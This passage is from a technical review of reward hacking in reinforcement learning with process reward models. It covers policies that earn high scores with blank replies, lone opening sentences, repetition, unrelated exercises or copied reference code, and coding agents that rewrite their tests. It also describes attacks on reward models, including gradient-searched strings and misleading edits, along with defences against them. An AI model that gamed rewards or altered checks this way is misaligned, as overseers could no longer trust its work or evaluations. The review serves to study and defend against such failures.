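*ScalePRM* shows that a generative PRM can also reward bad responses. In one example, Aya walks nine kilometres at different speeds and stops at a coffee shop, and the question is how many minutes one of the walks takes. The model correctly found that her original speed is 2.5 kilometres per hour, but gave 2.5 as its answer instead of continuing to the correct one, 204 minutes. It then added an unrelated exercise, multiplying a small matrix by −1/2, which it solved correctly and repeated. The PRM gave the response the maximum reward of 1.0.

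The reward in these runs was the PRM's score for the whole response, and the added exercise seems to have made that score less dependent on the original question. Training rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. A reward model that scored only the final answer also failed, but not until about update 400.

The fix was a format rule that rewards a response only if it has exactly one answer tag and one boxed expression, with no text after the answer. The rule can be applied without knowing the correct answers, but it works only against the forms of gaming that its designers anticipated.

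### Repeated critiques

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models as judges that compare two responses and write critiques of them. Part of the reward depended on how closely the critiques matched those of human annotators, which the team first measured by recall, the share of the annotators' points that the model also made. Extra points cannot lower recall, so the model wrote far too many, and its benchmark results fell while its training reward rose.

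The team then used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of the model's points that match a human one). In longer runs, the model repeated identical critiques. Its outputs became very long and its reward for critiques rose, but it chose the better response less often.

Repetition can raise the F1 score if the scoring model counts each copy separately. Suppose the annotators made two points, and the model makes one of them plus three others that don't match. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and the F1 score is 0.33. Five more copies of the matching point raise precision to 6/9 and the F1 score to 0.57. The reward was 1 for any score above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the copies would raise the reward from 0 to 1. The team changed the scoring prompt to check for repeated arguments first.

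### Repetition that the answer checker accepts

Checking final answers prevented the near-empty replies in PURE's main mixed runs, but the checker examines only those answers, not the rest of the response. In the Qwen2.5-7B run with doubled step rewards, Cheng and colleagues tracked how many responses reached the 8,192-token limit and how many were highly repetitive. Until update 360, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than right ones, but this did not disrupt training. No response with a right answer was highly repetitive or reached the limit.

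The first such responses with right answers appeared at update 361. By update 365, rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply. Each update changed the weights only once, so the collapse took at most five changes. Responses kept getting longer and more repetitive until about update 380.

The team calls these responses pseudo-positive because the checker accepts them even though the model shouldn't imitate them. The way credit is assigned may explain why they did so much damage. The reward for a right answer applies to every token, including repeated ones, while the min-form gives a return of zero to everything after the worst step. Repetition after that step still earns the answer reward and gets almost no penalty from the PRM. A response of 8,192 tokens also has about ten times as many tokens to reinforce as one of 800.

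To discourage repetition, the team gave repetitive responses a reward of 0 for the answer even when it was right. It detected them by measuring how far the text from each position matches the text from every other position. This did not help much because, according to Cheng and colleagues, the model learned to repeat the same content in slightly different words, which the detector misses. The PRM did not catch the repetition either, because its training data contained no such text.

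The repair may also have failed because it affected too few problems. In PURE's main mixed runs, only a tenth of the problems had known answers. If the same was true here, the repair changed the rewards for about six of the 64 problems in each update. On the others, the model could still gain reward from the step scores by repeating itself, because PURE's soft minimum leaves a small gain from padding, and this run had doubled that gain. A run that also withheld step rewards from repetitive responses would help to separate the two explanations.

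### Gaming in code

A checker that runs programs can be just as narrow. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups cases by what the model exploits: superficial features of the text, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator or the environment. The environment group includes coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

*Kevin* (2025) describes related behaviour in models trained to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The models had to replace a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program, inherited its code or called it from an error handler. Programs written this way produce correct results without containing a new kernel.

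The team explains that a weak model is especially prone to this because, if all its real attempts fail, the copied programs are the only ones with a positive reward. Normalising the advantages within the group then makes the update towards those programs larger.

The team switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, but it still took a partial shortcut. When asked to combine several operations into one kernel, it combined only the simple ones and left the computationally heavy ones, such as convolutions, to PyTorch. The team then gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's built-in functions for these operations.

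## Re-running PURE with other reward models and several seeds

PURE's stable runs all used the same process reward model (PRM), and the paper reports only one run per setting. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology (EPFL), tests two new PRMs with three random seeds per setting. It uses PURE's code and min-form credit assignment to train the same three policies on hard MATH problems. With one PRM, training collapsed on all three policies, even when a tenth of the problems had checked answers. With the other, both mathematics models finished training without any sign of reward hacking.

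The two PRMs have the same architecture and base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (a general model with 14 billion parameters), and both learned from the solutions in PRM800K. The human-label PRM also used the step labels in that dataset, while the label-free PRM used no step labels or known answers.

### Learning to find mistakes without labels

The label-free PRM learns from the base model's own judgement of where a solution first goes wrong. To test a candidate position, the team inserts a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the step at that position. The base model's probabilities for these signs give the candidate's score:

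$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

Here j is the candidate position of the first mistake, $p_t^+$ is the probability of a plus after step t, and $p_j^-$ is the probability of a minus after step j. The candidate "no mistake" has a plus after every step, so the first term drops out. If the probabilities of a plus after three steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a first mistake at step 3 has the highest score, log(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) = log 0.50, while "no mistake" has a score of log 0.22.

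The base model is a weak judge when it scores solutions one at a time, so the team puts about 13 of them in a row, each with its candidate signs. The model then judges each solution using the earlier ones as worked examples. The PRM proposes a position for every solution, and reinforcement learning makes proposals with a high joint score more likely. Once trained, the PRM scores each solution separately.

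This training had its own reward-hacking problem. The joint score could become very high if the PRM marked the first step as wrong in every solution, or found no mistake in any of them, because the base model could then predict the same signs from the earlier solutions. The team added a penalty for when more than about three quarters of a batch falls into these two patterns.

The two PRMs are about equally good at choosing among finished answers, although they performed differently in training. When each picked the best of eight answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 60.0% with the human-label PRM and 60.1% with the label-free one.

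### Which runs survived

Each run was set to last 532 updates, or four passes through the problems. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across seeds, and the average column is computed from the three means. "Mixed" means step rewards on every problem plus checked answers on a tenth of them. "Collapsed" means reward hacking began before the end of the run for at least one seed, in which case the team tested the last checkpoint before the hacking began.

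| Model and reward | MATH-500 | Minerva | Olympiad | Average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | |
| Checked answers | 74.1 ± 0.8 | 34.2 ± 1.0 | 34.8 ± 1.0 | 47.7 | Finished |
| Human-label PRM | – | – | – | – | Collapsed too early to test |
| Human-label PRM, mixed | 75.4 ± 0.0 | 29.4 ± 4.7 | 36.9 ± 0.4 | 47.2 | Collapsed |
| Label-free PRM | 73.2 ± 0.4 | 35.0 ± 1.3 | 37.5 ± 1.1 | 48.6 | Collapsed |
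| Label-free PRM, mixed | 73.2 ± 1.4 | 35.8 ± 0.6 | 35.7 ± 1.9 | 48.2 | Collapsed |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | | | | | |
| Checked answers | 80.1 ± 0.8 | 35.9 ± 0.4 | 41.8 ± 0.4 | 52.6 | Finished |
| Human-label PRM | – | – | – | – | Collapsed too early to test |
| Human-label PRM, mixed | – | – | – | – | Collapsed too early to test |
| Label-free PRM | 82.9 ± 0.4 | 37.9 ± 1.0 | 42.1 ± 1.3 | 54.3 | Finished |
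| Label-free PRM, mixed | 82.1 ± 1.3 | 36.3 ± 2.2 | 43.8 ± 0.2 | 54.1 | Finished |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B** | | | | | |
| Checked answers | 70.0 ± 0.4 | 26.0 ± 0.2 | 33.5 ± 1.0 | 43.2 | Finished |
| Human-label PRM | 74.7 ± 0.3 | 27.8 ± 0.6 | 35.0 ± 1.0 | 45.8 | Collapsed |
| Human-label PRM, mixed | 74.4 ± 1.2 | 28.7 ± 1.3 | 36.3 ± 0.6 | 46.5 | Collapsed |
| Label-free PRM | 73.5 ± 1.2 | 31.8 ± 0.8 | 36.6 ± 0.6 | 47.3 | Finished |
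| Label-free PRM, mixed | 74.3 ± 0.5 | 31.5 ± 0.8 | 35.8 ± 0.5 | 47.2 | Finished |

With the human-label PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 updates, before the code had saved its first checkpoint. This probably wasn't due to one unlucky seed. When one seed failed before the first checkpoint in the mixed setting on Qwen2.5-7B, the team averaged the other two, so the empty rows for Qwen2.5-Math-7B suggest that none of its seeds reached a checkpoint.

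Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent collapse with the human-label PRM on any of the three policies. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took several hundred updates to collapse, and for at least one seed it collapsed earlier with both rewards than with step rewards alone. The team suggests that a larger share of checked answers or a different weighting of the two rewards might help.

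All 12 runs that combined the label-free PRM with a mathematics model reached the last update. Cheng and colleagues considered reward hacking inevitable with step scores alone, and their own run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B lasted about 270 updates. The 12 runs lasted almost twice as long, though they might have failed with more training.

The label-free PRM also gave higher average accuracy than checked answers for every policy, by 0.9, 1.7 and 4.1 points in the order of the table. The 4.1-point gain is partly due to a weak baseline. In the original PURE experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 46.0% on these three benchmarks with checked answers alone, 2.9 points more than in the re-run, and the gain over that figure would be 1.3 points. Adding checked answers to the label-free PRM did not improve the average for any policy, whereas PURE's mixed setting had beaten its other two settings in most comparisons.

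### Differences between seeds

The re-run estimates how much scores vary between seeds, which the PURE paper does not. Excluding one extreme case, the standard deviation across seeds is about one point on each benchmark. With that much variation, two runs that differ only in their seed will score at least 2.8 points apart on a benchmark about one time in twenty. Many of the gaps between PURE's settings are no larger than 2.8 points. The re-run did not include the two smallest tests, AIME24 and AMC23, where scores probably vary more.

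The extreme case is the human-label PRM in the mixed setting on Qwen2.5-7B. Its two usable runs both scored 75.4% on MATH-500, but their standard deviation of 4.7 on Minerva Math implies a gap of 6.6 points, or about 18 questions.

With three seeds per setting, the difference between two averages in the table has a standard error of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points, depending on how strongly a run's three scores are correlated. The label-free PRM's lead over checked answers is therefore larger than seed noise on the two mathematics models, but not clearly so on Qwen2.5-7B.

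### Blank replies and opening sentences

After collapsing, every policy trained with the human-label PRM wrote empty or extremely short responses, such as two line breaks. The PRM gave these a reward of about 0.65. The Qwen2.5-7B policy began writing them around update 30. In some runs, the model switched much later, around update 300 in one case, to continuing the instructions in the prompt with sentences such as "You do not need to box your final answer".

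These rewards help explain why the checked answers were not enough to fix the problem. Checked answers add only about 0.1 on average to the reward for a right answer, so a blank reply that scores 0.65 gets a higher reward than a correct solution whose worst step scores below 0.55.

With the label-free PRM, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write the first sentence of a correct solution and stop. When asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, its whole response was that there are two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3. The PRM gave this response a reward of 0.99. The behavior began around update 100 and continued for the rest of training.

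The team calls this hacking milder because the text is sensible and correct, but the replies still don't answer the question. The team also puts them in the same class as PURE's one-step responses, but in Cheng and colleagues' example of that class, the single step contained an entire solution. A reply with only an opening sentence is closer to "Thank you.", since both avoid mistakes by leaving out the work.

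### Labels or training method?

The two PRMs differ in their labels and their training method (supervised learning for one, reinforcement learning for the other). To separate the effects of these differences, the team used supervised learning to train a third PRM on labels produced by the label-free PRM. When trained with this third PRM, Qwen2.5-7B no longer collapsed into blank replies, but it still hacked the reward, this time by writing a full solution as one long step.

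The team concludes that the type of hacking comes mainly from the pattern of labels. The test supports this for blank replies, but it covers only Qwen2.5-7B, the one policy that also collapsed with the label-free PRM. It therefore doesn't explain why the mathematics models avoided collapse. Training them with the third PRM would be a more direct test. The team suggests that learning without labels may keep a PRM from overfitting to quirks of human labelling, but it leaves the precise cause open.

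Cheng and colleagues had traced the long single step to a baseline that penalised extra steps, and they replaced that baseline. The behaviour returned in a re-run of their code, which suggests a second cause. That cause may be the minimum itself, since a response with one step has only one PRM score that could be low. The published example reaches the right answer, so this form of hacking may reduce accuracy less than the other two.

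### Differences from PURE's stable runs

The human-label PRM and PURE's own PRM were both trained on PRM800K, yet PURE's mixed run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed stable for 500 updates. The two set-ups differed in several ways.

| | PURE's runs | Re-run with the human-label PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Base model of the PRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| Weights trained in the PRM | All | Small added matrices and a new output network |
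| Step scores | −1 to 1 | Probabilities from 0 to 1 |
| Learning rate, step rewards alone | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning rate, mixed | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Longest response, mathematics models | 8,192 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Checkpoint tested | Best | Last before hacking |

The higher learning rate could have sped up the collapse with step rewards alone, but it cannot explain the results of the mixed runs, because both studies used the same rate for those. The PRM that failed was twice as large as PURE's, so a larger model did not prevent the failure. PURE's PRM was trained from a mathematics model, which may have helped it score unusual responses more accurately.

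The score range could matter more. If the re-run used the probabilities without converting them to PURE's signed scale, mistakes could not produce negative returns. The reversal described earlier, in which a weak last step earns more than a strong one, would then affect every solution, not only those without a detected mistake. But the label-free PRM had the same score range, and its runs on the mathematics models still finished, so the range alone does not cause collapse.

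Pan and colleagues write in their survey that the min-form credit rule suppresses reward hacking and allows strong performance with little supervision. In the re-run, this was true with PURE's PRM but not with a larger PRM trained on the same human labels. The results fit better with *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey in which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find the advantage of PRMs in reinforcement learning unclear and warn of severe reward hacking.

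### Other uses of the worst step

*Linking Process to Outcome* includes PURE as a baseline on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the same three benchmarks, PURE averages 47.8% with step rewards alone and 54.6% with both step rewards and checked answers, compared with 50.9% for checked answers alone. The 54.6% average matches PURE's published results, but the 47.8% average is seven points lower than the published figure. The reward proposed in *Linking Process to Outcome*, which sums step scores that are never positive, averages 52.4% alone and 55.2% with checked answers.

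PURE's scores in that comparison may come from the released models instead of new training. If so, the comparison re-tests the models but not the method. PURE with both rewards got 28 of the 40 AMC23 questions right, five fewer than in the original paper. Either way, the lower score adds to the doubts about the AMC23 score behind PURE's best-known result.

*PRPO* re-implements PURE with the original temperature of 0.1 and answer rewards of 0 or 1. The other methods in its comparison use answer rewards of −1 or 1 and a penalty for long responses, so differences in accuracy may not come from the credit rule. The paper also reports that each update took 73% longer with a PRM scoring the steps. At that rate, a run with a PRM that needed only 30% as many updates would still take about 52% as long as a run without one.

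The worst step can also guide PRM training. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a PRM from final answers alone by combining its step scores in a softmax-weighted sum, the same type of formula as PURE's soft minimum. The resulting PRM beats others trained only on outcomes but still trails those trained on human step labels. The paper leaves the use of this PRM in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

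*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) directly compares the average and the minimum of the step scores, which the PURE experiments do not. It trains a model to write tests that reveal bugs in code. Several of its runs combine the step scores into one number and add it to the outcome reward for the whole response, an approach known as PRM-as-outcome. With GRPO on outcomes alone, 25.17% of tests met both success criteria. Using the average lowered that share, while using the minimum raised it to 26.77%. Giving each step its own advantage raised it further, to 27.69%, so the minimum was a useful summary of the step scores but did not capture all the information in them.

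## Attacking and stress-testing process reward models

The two PRMs in the EPFL re-run were equally good at choosing among finished answers, but the mathematics models could finish training with only one of them. Finding such a difference by training a policy takes a lot of compute, so several teams have tried to find a PRM's weaknesses beforehand. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran three increasingly severe tests. They edited finished solutions, searched for strings of tokens that raise a PRM's score, and trained a policy against the PRM.

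The team tested two families of open PRMs. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so the team used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B judges whether each step is correct, so the team used the lowest step score instead. This model, called the Qwen PRM below, is not the one PURE used.

### Editing finished solutions

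The first test used solutions from *ProcessBench* (2024), the benchmark for finding the first mistake in a solution. GPT-4o, a general language model, edited them in eight ways. Four of the edits change only the wording or the order of phrases within a step, so they should not affect the score. The other four remove or alter the question, or add a false assumption to the reasoning. The table gives the average change in score.

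| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording barely changed either PRM's scores, but breaking the logic had very uneven effects. When GPT-4o added a false assumption, the Qwen PRM's score usually fell by about 1 but sometimes hardly changed. If every change had been either −1 or 0, the average of −0.78 would mean the PRM failed to penalize about one false assumption in five.

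Tiwari and colleagues give conflicting results for solutions paired with the wrong question. In their text, Skywork reliably penalises these solutions, with score changes peaking near −0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly keeps its high scores. In their summary table, however, the Qwen PRM has the larger average drop. Skywork's average change is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of the solutions could have lost 0.8 or more. If the table is right, the Qwen PRM reacted more strongly than Skywork to every kind of damage except a missing question, which undercuts their claim that the two PRMs have opposite blind spots.

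An earlier paper, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), found that removing the question makes little difference. Using the PRM Skywork 7B to pick the best of 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 67.4%, and accuracy was still 67.2% when the PRM saw only the solutions. Almost all of the gain disappeared when the questions were swapped (64.7%) or the second half of each solution was removed (64.5%).

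Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend more on whether a text is coherent than on whether it solves the problem. Their results also fit a weaker conclusion, because a solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a PRM can infer much of the question from them. The drop with swapped questions also shows that the PRM uses the question when it has one. Still, the finding fits the *ScalePRM* example in which a policy earned full reward by adding a correct solution to an unrelated exercise.

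*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) compared five PRMs on 4,687 solutions, using edits that leave the final answer unchanged. Adding redundant steps raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than a tenth in 47.6% of solutions. Math-Shepherd's PRM was most sensitive to the order of the steps. Reordering them lowered the correlation between its scores and correctness by 0.152, from 0.381. A PRM's accuracy on ordinary solutions was a poor predictor of its robustness to these edits.

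The 47.6% figure probably overstates the problem. The threshold is relative, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts, and the team inserted mistakes into half of the solutions it generated, which should lower their starting scores.

### Searching for a string that raises the score

Tiwari and colleagues' second test requires access to the PRM's weights. For a batch B of flawed solutions, they used gradients to search for a single string e that maximises

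$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(q,\tau)\in B} R(q,\tau\oplus e)\;-\;\lambda\,\Omega(e)$$

Here R is the PRM's score for question q and solution τ with the string added. The search begins with a mixture of possible tokens at each position of the string. Ω measures how spread out these mixtures are, and raising λ during the search pushes each one towards a single real token.

The team ran the search on eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems, then tried the resulting string on eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems.

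| PRM | Solutions | No string | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | Used in the search | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork 1.5B | New | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | Used in the search | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Skywork 7B | New | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen PRM | Used in the search | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
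| Qwen PRM | New | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

A 100-token string raised the score from Skywork 1.5B from 0.237 to 0.954 and worked almost as well on new solutions. Such strings consist mostly of ordinary connecting words and formatting. Because the same string was used for every problem, it couldn't have contained a valid argument for any of them. The larger Skywork model's scores rose by only about 0.06, and the Qwen PRM's scores fell on the solutions used in the search.

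Each set had only eight solutions, which is very few. Without any string, the Qwen PRM's average was 0.658 on one set and 0.287 on the other, a gap larger than most of the effects in the table. The attacks also differed between the two families. The team put the string after the solution for Skywork, but between the question and the solution for the Qwen PRM, because text after the first mistake cannot raise the lowest score.

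The failed search is only weak evidence that the Qwen PRM is safe. Every string it produced lowered the scores in the search set, so the search method may work badly on this PRM. The search is harder when only the lowest step score counts, because the gradient then carries information about one step at a time.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen PRM's resistance to the use of the minimum step score, and an experiment in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) supports them. Shihab and Afrin started from correct solutions to GSM8K problems and searched for edits that make the answer wrong but raise the Qwen PRM's score. When they averaged the step scores, padding with confident but empty verification steps produced 44 successful attacks, the best of which raised the score by 0.294. When they used the lowest step score instead, they found one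 successful attack. The network was the same in both cases, so most of the protection came from how the scores were combined.

### Training a policy against the same PRMs

For the third test, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only PRM scores as the reward. They made one run with Skywork 1.5B and another with the Qwen PRM.

With Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems. The policy wrote elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, saying that it would now solve the problem step by step.

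To find out what had raised the Skywork reward, the team rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions averaged 0.246 and the trained policy's 0.641. After rephrasing, the trained policy's average fell to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%$$

of the gain. The team attributes the other 57% to content. Since the policy still solved almost no problems in training, this content was probably not better mathematics. It could be a fuller layout or more steps, which survive rephrasing.

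The 43% figure would be more reliable if the team had also rephrased the untrained policy's solutions, because rephrasing may itself change the scores. That effect is probably small, since rephrasing lowered Skywork 7B's scores by only 0.02 on average in the first test. The first test suggested that wording barely affects these PRMs' scores, but wording added 0.169 to the policy's reward in training. The test missed this effect because rephrasing a solution produces a typical new wording, while reinforcement learning selects the rare wordings that score unusually well.

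The training runs have limits. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters can hardly solve AIME problems, so accuracy had little room to fall, and correct solutions were too rare for training to reinforce them often. The runs show that the reward can rise without any gain in accuracy, but they don't show how much harm the PRMs would do on problems the policy can solve. The two PRMs also differ in size, and the team did not train against Skywork 7B, the model that had partly resisted the string search.

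The runs gave each response a single score, so they did not test per-step credit like PURE's. That difference matters little for the collapse under the Qwen PRM, because PURE would also give a one-step response that step's score.

### Why the most resistant PRM failed fastest

The Qwen PRM resisted the string search best but failed fastest in training. These results are compatible because the string search only adds text to a solution. Extra steps can't raise the minimum step score, although text placed before a low-scoring step may change that step's score. A policy can also leave out the flawed step, so using the minimum as the reward favors saying little, as PURE's own runs had shown.

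Shihab and Afrin acknowledge that an edit can raise the minimum by removing or rewriting the lowest-scoring step, but their search was not designed to find shorter solutions. It used five kinds of edit: unjustified conclusions, padding, authoritative language, a changed final number and repetition of the wrong answer. When they fine-tuned the PRM on the attacks they had found and searched again, the number of successful attacks fell from 44 to 1. This shows that fine-tuning helped against these five kinds of edit, but not whether it would help against a policy that stops after one sentence.

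They also show why testing nearly every known type of attack doesn't guarantee a limit on how severe the worst one can be. In a simulation with 576 attack types of known severity, they repaired every type that the search had found. At 96% coverage, the worst remaining attack was still 62% as severe as the worst original one. At 99.8% coverage, with one type left, it was 15% as severe. To bound the worst case, a tester would need to know how similar each untested attack is to a tested one and how quickly the PRM's errors can change between similar texts.

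The collapses described so far suggest a check that takes less work. Before training, a team could use the PRM to score blank replies, greetings and solutions cut off after the first sentence, then compare the results with its scores for full solutions from the policy. In the EPFL re-run, blank replies and lone opening sentences earned high scores regardless of the policy, so a team could have measured those scores in advance. The check can reveal a dangerous shortcut, but it doesn't show how soon a policy will find it, because the label-free PRM also overrated opening sentences in the runs where the mathematics models never exploited this.

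### What error-finding benchmarks predict

Developers usually compare PRMs by their accuracy at finding mistakes. *ProcessBench* tests whether a model can identify the earliest wrong step in a solution, or recognize that every step is correct. Mistakes include wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications. The benchmark does not score steps after the first mistake, because it is debatable whether a valid deduction from a wrong number counts as correct.

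The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Here a is the share of faulty solutions in which the PRM finds the first mistake, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts in full. A PRM that accepts every solution has b = 1 but a = 0, so its F1 is zero.

According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the benchmark has 3,400 cases, and the PRMs available when it was released generally failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They often did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. The Qwen PRM is among the stronger ones and had the best overall result in a comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

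A high F1 score did not prevent collapse in training. The Qwen PRM averages an F1 of about 73 over the four parts of the benchmark, but Tiwari and colleagues' policy exploited it within 100 updates. PURE's PRM averaged 57.5, and its run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores alone lasted about 270 updates. The label-free PRM averages only 48.4 and finds the first mistake in 34% of faulty solutions to the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. Yet the same policy trained on its scores for all 532 updates without collapsing.

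The three cases differ in policy, problems and algorithm, so they can't show that accuracy does harm. The cleanest comparison would be between the label-free PRM and the human-label PRM trained on the same solutions, but *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* gives no ProcessBench score for the human-label PRM. The paper concludes, more modestly, that accuracy is an incomplete proxy for usefulness.

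One reason for the mismatch is that the benchmark consists of attempted solutions by language models that were not trained to score well with the PRM, whereas a policy in training soon writes a different kind of text. Another is that F1 depends only on which side of a threshold each score falls, while training also depends on the size of the scores.

### Accuracy and reward variance

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why the gaps between a reward model's scores matter. They define accuracy as the share of response pairs the model ranks correctly. The policy gradient depends on how far apart the scores are, which accuracy doesn't measure. If all the responses a policy is likely to write get nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero and learning is slow, even when the ranking is perfect.

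The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

Suppose half of a policy's responses are right, and one reward model scores right answers 0.51 and wrong ones 0.49, while another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both have perfect accuracy, but the second model's rewards have 1,600 times the variance, so the first model's lower bound on training time is about 12 times as high. GRPO would cancel this particular difference because it divides by the standard deviation, but PURE's RLOO advantage does not.

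The main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, to write responses that people would prefer. A separate, stronger reward model served as the ground truth. Five reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's responses and responses from an existing dataset. A sixth ranked all responses perfectly but gave them very similar scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
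|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, similar scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the artificial one lowers the correlation for accuracy.

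The middle row of the table is the most relevant to ProcessBench. That reward model did much better than the first one on the dataset, but worse on the policy's own outputs. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A benchmark like ProcessBench, which is made of other models' solutions, can mislead in the same way.

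High variance does not prevent hacking, however. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance for every policy also produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise accordingly. The best reward model also differed between policies, much as the label-free PRM's success did in the EPFL re-run. Razin and colleagues studied reward models that score whole responses for human preference, so the correlations they found may not carry over to PRMs in mathematics.

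### Training a PRM to accept fewer wrong steps

A benchmark score also may not show which kind of mistake a PRM makes. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Qwen PRM accepted about 95% of the correct steps in PRMBench, but also 69.3% of the wrong ones. The paper attributes this bias partly to the training data, since 73.1% of the labelled steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout.

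They argue that accepting a wrong step (a false positive) does more harm than rejecting a correct one (a false negative), and prove this for best-of-N selection with a reward model that only accepts or rejects. If a share p of the policy's answers are right and the reward model accepts all of them, along with a share α of the wrong ones, the accuracy of the selected answer approaches

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha}$$

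as N grows. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the limit is 46% however many answers the policy writes. If the reward model instead rejects half of the right answers but never accepts a wrong one, 16 answers already give about 93%, and more answers bring the figure close to 100%.

Their remedy, PRISM (Precision Ranking for Improved Step Modeling), fine-tunes a PRM on pairs of steps that could follow the same partial solution. The loss for each pair is

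$$-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{correct}}-r_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the correct step's lead grows, whatever the absolute scores are. Existing labels in PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the team took later steps from the same solution and labelled them as wrong at the current point. Such a step is relevant and may be true, but it comes too early. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Training starts with pairs that the PRM already separates clearly and moves on to closer ones.

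With PRISM, the Qwen PRM accepted 47.1% of wrong steps, down from 69.3%, but it rejected 12.7% of correct steps, up from 4.3%.

The team then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, once with each version of the PRM. The last column of the table converts the percentages into numbers of questions, using the usual size of each test set.

| Benchmark | Original Qwen PRM | PRISM | Change in right answers |
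|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.16% | 42.53% | +150 |
| MATH-500 | 14.20% | 15.80% | +8 |
| AMC | 3.61% | 9.64% | +5 |
| AIME | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 6.25% | 5.88% | −1 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.04% | 4.00% | −7 |

Nearly all of the improvement is on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark. The results also don't include the policy's score before training, so it is unclear whether PRISM improved the policy or only damaged it less than the original PRM did.

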